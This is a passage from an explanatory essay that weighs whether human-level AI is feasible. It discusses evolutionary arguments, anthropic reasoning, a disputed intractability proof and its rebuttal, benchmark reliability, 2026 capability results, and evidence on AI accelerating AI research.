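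Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection often works against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of it goes into other things, such as the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. The same fatal mutations also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding all this could reduce the computing power needed by many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce even the highest estimate to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the power of about 25 Fugaku supercomputers, while a saving of 5 would leave it at 10³⁹ FLOP/s.

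The estimate also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. A physically exact simulation of the ancestral environment would take far too much computation, but Shulman and Bostrom doubted that one would be necessary. They thought an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Engineers could instead give the programs robot bodies and run them in the real world, but then important steps in evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

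Shulman and Bostrom concluded that engineers probably couldn't reduce the computing power this approach needs by enough to make it work soon. Their conclusion doesn't apply to other methods of building human-level AI.

### Observation selection effects

Both uses of evolution assume that it wasn't extraordinarily hard for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that we can't infer this from the fact that intelligence did evolve, because we would have made the same observation however hard it was.

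They compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. If there are enough planets, human-level intelligence will evolve somewhere even under the second hypothesis. The people there will look back and find that evolution produced them, just as we do.

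This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. A reporter who interviews only lottery winners will find that all of them bought a winning ticket, so she can't tell from the interviews whether the chance of winning was one in ten or one in ten million.

Philosophers have not settled what we should infer from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the problem with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Suppose you are one of these people and know how God filled the rooms. You then see that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

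According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is a chosen group, such as all humans. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely on heads as on tails, and the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

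Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before you know your room number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so the two updates cancel and the probability of heads is 50%.

The two approaches disagree just as sharply about evolution. If we use the self-sampling assumption and our reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved, then under both Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence, every member of that class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. The fact that we evolved therefore gives us no reason by itself to prefer Non-hard Intelligence.

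If we add the self-indication assumption, our existence becomes overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now think Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Even if biologists then found evidence that raised the odds of Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion, this person should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

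The self-indication assumption rules out Hard Intelligence for practical purposes, but it doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. We appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers would find themselves on an old planet in an apparently empty galaxy.

Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion with so little attention to biology. The assumption has other strange consequences. Anyone who starts with even a tiny probability that there are infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it after applying the assumption. Philosophers who accept this can consider the evolutionary argument safe from the objection, but everyone else has to look at the details of how evolution went.

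### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should expect to find that every step leading to their own intelligence happened at least once, but they have no such guarantee about steps elsewhere in the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which the same trait develops independently in separate lineages, is therefore evidence that the trait isn't hard to evolve.

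Shulman and Bostrom explain this with echolocation, which human ancestors didn't need. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses, that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers like us, or that it evolves on 100% of them. Discovering that bats have it makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

Several kinds of intelligent behaviour have evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The elephant lineage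 separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and elephants show mental abilities comparable to those of the great apes.

These animals make it unlikely that learning, memory or tool use was the nearly impossible step, but they are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence. An octopus's brain may work on principles that can't be extended to produce human abilities, much as a traditional chess program can't be extended to do other work. All these animals also inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once, so neurons may have been very unlikely to evolve. The ancestor may have had some less visible advantage as well. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins that the ancestor already had.

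Evolution has gone from crow-level to human-level intelligence only once. This weakens Moravec's comparison with flight, which evolved separately in birds, bats and insects. But the lack of a second human-level species isn't strong evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to reach this level may usually prevent others from doing so. People have driven many species extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

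### What the timing of evolution shows

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the late appearance of intelligence on Earth suggests that intelligence is rare. The Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, and intelligence took more than 4 billion of them to appear. The average time evolution would need to produce intelligence, if nothing cut it short, has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about the same. If evolution usually needed much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. The remaining possibility is that it usually needs far more time than a planet has, in which case most planets with life never produce intelligence.

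The same reasoning puts a limit on the number of hard steps, meaning steps that would take longer, on average, than the planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared the process to picking a series of locks by trial and error. Suppose there are five locks, with average picking times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Many people try to open all five within an hour, and we hear only from those who succeed. For them, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. The time left at the end of the hour is, on average, about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next.

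The Earth will remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years. If intelligence required hundreds of hard steps, nearly all the planets that completed them would have done so with much less time left. In Hanson's model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about 80% of its habitable period had passed, so the proportion of successful planets that finish at least as early is 0.8ⁿ. That proportion is 21% for seven hard steps, about 1% for 20, and about two in ten billion for 100.

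Hard steps also tend to be spread fairly evenly through the history of a successful planet. Two of them are unlikely to fall within the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one did.

But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A lock that took a million years to pick on average would still appear to take only a fraction of an hour if we heard only about attempts that succeeded within an hour. Two steps, each with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰⁰, would fit the timing and make intelligence as rare as the Hard Intelligence hypothesis supposes.

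Shulman and Bostrom accept that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but they still think it should make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible. The probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard. Evidence from convergent evolution and timing rules out many of these ways, including the ones most relevant to AI, so the sum goes down. If intelligence depended on a lucky accident at the origin of life, engineers wouldn't have to repeat it, because they don't have to make living cells. A lucky accident in the design of brains would be more of a problem for them, but the evidence against extreme difficulty is better there.

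This gives premise 3 some support, but Shulman and Bostrom don't quantify it, which would be hard to do. On a related question, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that theorists have begun to study mathematically which abilities can evolve in a reasonable number of generations (Aaronson, 2011). They are nowhere near being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve.

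### A proof that machines can't learn to be human-like?

AI companies usually train their systems on enormous amounts of text and other material that people have produced, rather than trying to repeat evolution. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of training can't produce human-level AI within any realistic time, and offers a proof.

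They claim that the task is intractable, in the technical sense that no efficient method for solving it exists. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 1,000, *n*² is a million, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check that many possibilities.

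Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example consists of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use these examples to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a roughly human way. The program succeeds if

P(A(s) is in B(s)) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n).

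Here *s* is a situation drawn at random and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, |B| is their number, and B(s) is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The last term, ε(n), is a small margin that can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some polynomial, such as 1/*n*³.

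For example, if there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would show only ten of them, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to be human-like only slightly more often than that. She doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

The other conditions are generous too. Her examples contain no errors, and she can use any method of learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

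### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given examples, each consisting of a string of zeros and ones, *x*, and a single digit, *y*, which is also zero or one. We know in advance that either some short, efficient program predicts *y* perfectly from *x*, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which of these is true.

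The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. This means that an efficient method for solving it would also provide efficient methods for a huge class of other problems, including Sudoku puzzles of any size. Nearly all experts believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues therefore depends on a version of the conjecture that covers methods using random choices.

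They prove their theorem by showing that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. The steps are as follows.

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour that a person would show in it.
3. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the one that does best.
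4. If this program predicts *y* clearly better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the only alternative was that no short program could do so. If it doesn't, then almost certainly there is no perfect program, since the method would have found something useful if there were one.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out. So, the proof concludes, Dr. Ingenia can't have an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.

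Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like in casual tests but will differ greatly from people in rigorous ones. They also argue that engineers couldn't get round the theorem by building separate models of language, reasoning and perception and then joining them. If both steps were tractable, the whole task would be too, which the theorem rules out.

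Van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists that relies on the 2024 proof. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates artificial general intelligence through machine learning. They argue that the time and data required grow so quickly with the complexity of situations that a system trained for hours, months or years can't have a person's general abilities.

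### The objection that brains exist

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that the search for a program that produces human behaviour is intractable. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one such program exists, the one that people's brains already run. They also allow this program to be fast. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The existence of human brains is an obvious objection to their claim, but it doesn't show that the search is easy.

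This is a good answer to the objection as it stands. If the proof is sound, someone could accept premise 2, that a machine could match the brain, and still reject premise 3 for machines that learn from human behaviour.

Evolution found the program, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because evolution didn't solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. It had no examples of human behaviour to imitate, and instead selected animals that survived and reproduced. It also took billions of years and may have depended on extreme luck.

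The same point limits what the theorem could show, even if the proof is sound. Dr. Ingenia can use any method she likes, but all her information comes from examples of what people do. Engineers can get information in other ways, such as by scanning a brain to emulate it, or by rewarding a program for solving problems whose answers they can check. A machine also needn't behave like a person to do the same intellectual tasks, since a program could prove a theorem or break into a computer in a way that no human would.

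The success of language models is also a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the proof, or with how van Rooij and colleagues apply it. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than chance, and language models have learned from examples to predict the next word of a human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Since intractability concerns what happens as *n* grows, they could argue that the models' success won't extend to situations of unlimited complexity, but people can't handle such situations either.

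### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof's central mistake is that it switches to a different problem partway through. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning as a problem in which Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but their proof allows any examples that a computer can generate efficiently.

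The mistake affects step 2 above. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a method that learns human behaviour efficiently. We can't infer from this how well it would do on the strings of digits in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which needn't resemble anything people do. If it failed on them, step 4 would give the wrong answer, and this would not contradict Hirahara's result.

The proof would work if AI-by-Learning required a method that could learn from every possible source of examples. But then it would show only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It wouldn't show that no efficient method can learn human behaviour.

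Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition, to illustrate the problem. If we replace human behaviour with the labels of these photographs, every step of the proof remains the same. The proof would therefore show that no machine can efficiently learn to classify the photographs, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

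A defender could suggest that the network somehow succeeded at an intractable task. Guerzhoy considers this a remote possibility and gives an even simpler example to rule it out: learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This task is plainly easy to learn, but the proof would apply to it just as well.

A problem can be intractable in general but easy in particular cases. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. No one knows an efficient method that works for every list, but efficient methods exist when each condition involves only two variables. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that learning it is one of the hard cases.

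Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which might make it easier to learn. Chess players follow the rules of the game, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning system can use such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Evolution has similarly prepared children's brains to learn from the people around them.

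Guerzhoy also considers how the proof might be repaired. People can follow many different algorithms, so perhaps some human behaviour is impossible for a machine to learn from examples. But people have limited memories and usually need pencil and paper for long calculations. If the examples include this written working, the calculations may be easy to learn. If the examples omit it, some behaviour may be unlearnable, but not in an interesting way. For instance, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but no human could either, so this wouldn't reveal a barrier to human-level intelligence.

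Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's by giving her perfect data and a low standard to meet, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on examples from any source. They can't conclude that the real task is at least as hard as hers without comparing the two effects.

Guerzhoy's reply defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. He says he hasn't proved that machines can efficiently learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown artificial general intelligence to be inevitable. He also allows that people may never find an inductive bias that suits the task. Since the proof was the main reason to think that learning from human behaviour must fail, premise 3 is now about as plausible as it was before the proof.

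### A program can exist without anyone being able to find it

The general worry behind the theorem doesn't depend on this proof. Aaronson discusses the worry in connection with the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a written conversation.

Aaronson first shows that a program that passes the test must exist in a purely mathematical sense. Suppose that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits of information before deciding whether the other is conscious. A table could list every such conversation and give a suitable next reply for each one. The table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a computer with enough memory could follow it. Aaronson concludes that critics can't reasonably claim that it is impossible for a computer to pass the test, and must instead claim that passing would take too much time, memory or some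 other resource.

One such claim is that every program that passes would be about as inefficient as the table. The brain is evidence against this. People hold conversations using brains with about 10¹¹ neurons. Aaronson thinks many supporters of AI believe the brain works like an efficient ordinary computer. If it does, an efficient program for conversation already exists.

In a footnote, Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a different possibility, which the existence of the brain doesn't rule out. An efficient program for simulating a brain may exist, but finding it could require an exponential amount of computation, so people might never be able to write it.

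Many mathematical problems seem to have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. It is easy to check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, and harder to find the two factors from 1,591 alone. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, multiplication is still quick, but the best known methods for ordinary computers would take far too long to find the factors, even though the factors exist and are short enough to write down. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difficulty.

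If intelligence were like this, the brain would be like a pair of factors someone had already written down. Evolution's success would show that a search can succeed, but not how much luck it needed. Engineers would still have an advantage over people trying to factor a large number, because they could examine the answer. If they could scan and emulate a brain, they could copy its program without searching for one. They might also learn enough from neuroscience or human behaviour to make the search much shorter.

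Aaronson wrote in 2011 that there was little prospect of proving that either running or writing such a program would take an astronomical amount of computation. Critics could only conjecture that it would, and a single human-level machine would refute that conjecture.

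## Have machines reached human level, and would they stop there?

A single human-level machine would settle premise 3, and some researchers argue that such machines already exist. The AI systems of late 2026 are far better than a capable person at some kinds of remote work and still worse at others.

### Proofs, programs and exams

The most impressive results are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

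In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how quickly a computer can multiply two large matrices (square tables of numbers). The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof puts it at exactly 9/4. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, was also made with AI that month.

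AI systems can also complete long software projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how AI translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. In another project, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system that would let a user gain unauthorized powers over a computer, and it drafted repairs. Such work is still expensive, but the cost is falling quickly.

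Scores on written tests have risen too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% when allowed to use tools.

### Why human level is not a single point

The same generation of models fails at work that many office employees do every week. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models could not yet automate that work. They also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of their games at its basic difficulty level.

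This unevenness is not new. Computers could beat people at chess long before they could hold a conversation, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. Moravec observed that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy, such as walking, but easily do some that people find hard. In its essay *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills".

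A machine with such a mix reaches human level at different times in different skills. By the time its weakest important skill matches a person's, its other skills may be far better. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them.

It also matters which people we compare the machine with. A system that matches the median person at writing contracts is much less useful than one that matches a good lawyer. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for a system that could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They place a machine that equals human experts at everything, but doesn't surpass them, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

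The assumption of no further growth is already false if we apply it to each skill separately, since no person can play chess as well as the best programs. It makes more sense when applied to a machine's abilities as a whole, including the planning, research and persuasion it would need to gain power. The new proofs don't clearly contradict this version. Outside researchers have since found their own proof of OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, which suggests capable people could have reached it with more time or a better idea.

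### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in the journal Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, since no individual can do every cognitive task and people also confidently assert false memories.

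Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, says it considers three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges who chatted with the model GPT-4.5 took it for the human 73% of the time. At the next level, a system wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves doctorate-level problems in several fields. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third.

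Some critics object that the right behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough table of replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature article's conclusion to functionalism, a theory of mind that he thinks gives too much weight to how a machine behaves. Like Searle's, these objections concern the meaning of "intelligence", while the argument for catastrophic risk depends only on what a machine can do.

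Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that the article starts from everything people can do and later dismisses control of a body as inessential. This is a fair criticism, but a machine that does only remote work doesn't need a body.

The objections about ability are more relevant. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. They cite an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

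Quattrociocchi and colleagues made their claim about long tasks before the proofs of October and November, and the translation of Bun is evidence against it. Their claim about dependence on people has held up better, and Epoch's experiment supports it. Genewein and colleagues also describe a fairly broad consensus that present methods aren't enough for human-level AI. The missing abilities include learning continually from experience and making reliable decisions in a changing environment, both of which a capable employee does.

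Critics say that language models need vastly more examples than a child does to learn. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays just as well as one who took a single year. This reply works for skills the machine already has, but less well for a new job, where nobody has collected the examples and the employer can't wait ten years.

On balance, Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case that machines have some form of general intelligence, but the machines haven't yet reached the level that premise 3 describes. If they had, an organisation like Epoch could hand over its remote work to them.

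### Do benchmarks mislead?

Much of the evidence for high ability comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. Landgrebe and Smith, who think human-level AI is impossible, argue that benchmark scores have misled people about how capable the models are.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model has to repair the software, and automatic tests then check the repair. Developers often reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, and the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). They also found that models from several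 companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI examined. A good model had kept failing these, and flawed problems are especially likely to be in that group. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked, which would make a model look worse than it was. The memorised solutions have the opposite effect, since a model can score well by recalling an answer it couldn't have worked out.

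A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen in training. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so memorization accounts for only part of the difference, and nobody knows how much.

Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems elsewhere, which they see as examples of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing words, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model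 and published only the best result. In October 2026, Epoch's reviewers approved one benchmark, judged three others flawed and lacked the information to judge four more.

These are good reasons to be cautious about any single score, including the one on Humanity's Last Exam, but they don't explain the proofs. A model can't memorise an answer that nobody has written down, and for matrix multiplication, the answer many experts expected was wrong. Programs such as Lean can also check every step of a formal proof, so a model can't succeed by sounding convincing.

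Quattrociocchi and colleagues had earlier objected that AI models solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly by searching through known techniques and recombining them, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. The second objection can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis or matrix multiplication, which mathematicians had studied intensively for decades. The first may still be true, but much human research also combines known techniques in new ways.

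The proofs are weaker evidence about work outside mathematics. A developer can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers and reward it whenever it is right. This is harder to do for managing a team or deciding which research project to fund. Even in software, which has automatic tests, Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-generated code for costly maintenance and failures in live systems. They agree, though, that language models are very effective when people review the code carefully.

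Even so, the evidence for premise 3 is much better than when it came mainly from evolution. Engineers have built machines that do some of the hardest intellectual work people do, without scanning a brain or repeating natural selection. Some ordinary human abilities may still be much harder to reproduce than mathematics, but critics now have to say which ones and why.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people don't have general intelligence either. They say evolution made people good at the tasks that helped their ancestors survive, and that people don't notice how bad they are at everything else.

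Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time. A programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

They report a reply from Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who say that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, a universal intelligence would act well in every possible environment, whereas a general one could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis and Musk think the brain is general in this sense, much as a Turing machine is.

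Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have unlimited time, memory or attention. Even if a brain could in principle learn any computable task, a real person can learn only a tiny fraction of such tasks. Both sides could accept this, but they disagree about whether "general" should describe what a brain could do with unlimited resources or what it can do in a lifetime.

The argument for catastrophic risk doesn't require a system that is good at everything. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, the brain doesn't prove that such a system is possible. It still proves that a physical system can have the particular range of abilities that people have, and this range was enough to produce science, armies and nuclear weapons.

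Their view also suggests that machines are unlikely to stop at human ability. If people are good at chess only by comparison with one another, there is no reason to expect machines to stop improving at Carlsen's level, and they have in fact continued to improve beyond it. The same could be true of other skills that there was little evolutionary pressure to perfect, such as writing software.

### Would progress stop near the human level?

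*The Problem* argues that there is no ceiling at human level, and its clearest example is the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never having beaten a professional player to never losing to the strongest ones. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games or strategy and surpassed every human player after three days of training.

The essay's other reasons concern hardware and evolution. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The human birth canal limited the size of a baby's brain, while engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution has also had little time to improve general intelligence since it appeared. These reasons make it unlikely that human intelligence is the best that physics allows, though they don't show how quickly anyone could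 improve on it.

One reason progress might slow near the human level in particular is that humans are doing the work. If designers find it harder to improve a machine as it approaches their own intelligence, people would get stuck near the human level even if that level were not special in itself. Martian designers would likewise get stuck near the Martian level.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One is what they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already worked out, so they may be very good at combining those concepts but unable to form new ones. They think a model trained only on what people knew before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. This resembles Hassabis's test, but with a cutoff much earlier than 1911. Genewein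 and colleagues say the barrier could keep individual systems at about the human level.

The other is the difficulty of evaluation. To improve a system, its developers need to know which of two answers is better, and this becomes hard when both answers are beyond their own ability. In Go, the rules determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero could keep improving after it had surpassed its developers. A proof checker can do the same for mathematics. There is no comparable check for a foreign policy or a business plan, and the results may take years to appear. Progress could therefore slow near the human level in some skills while continuing in others, which would make machines' abilities even more uneven than they are today.

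Growth could also stop for reasons unrelated to human intelligence. Developers might run short of good data, money or electricity. Governments might forbid more capable systems after an accident. The assumption of no further growth would then hold because governments chose it, and only for as long as the ban worked.

Against this, the resources that go into AI are growing extremely fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, that spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5 and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives

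1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective computing power each year. They don't know how much ability this will buy. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much computing power as the one before, a tenfold increase every year would produce only steady progress.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI probably won't level off around the human level, at least if we count what groups of AI systems can do together. A large group of human-level machines could achieve more than any person, so their conclusion could be true even if individual machines never improved beyond human level.

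### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If progress slows because people are reaching the limits of their ability, machines that help with the research might keep it going. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI helps with research at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

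According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

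*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the index mostly measures tasks with clear answers, so the usual doubts about benchmarks apply. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

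By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) adds that the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. The new model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and investment.

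A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say something different. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

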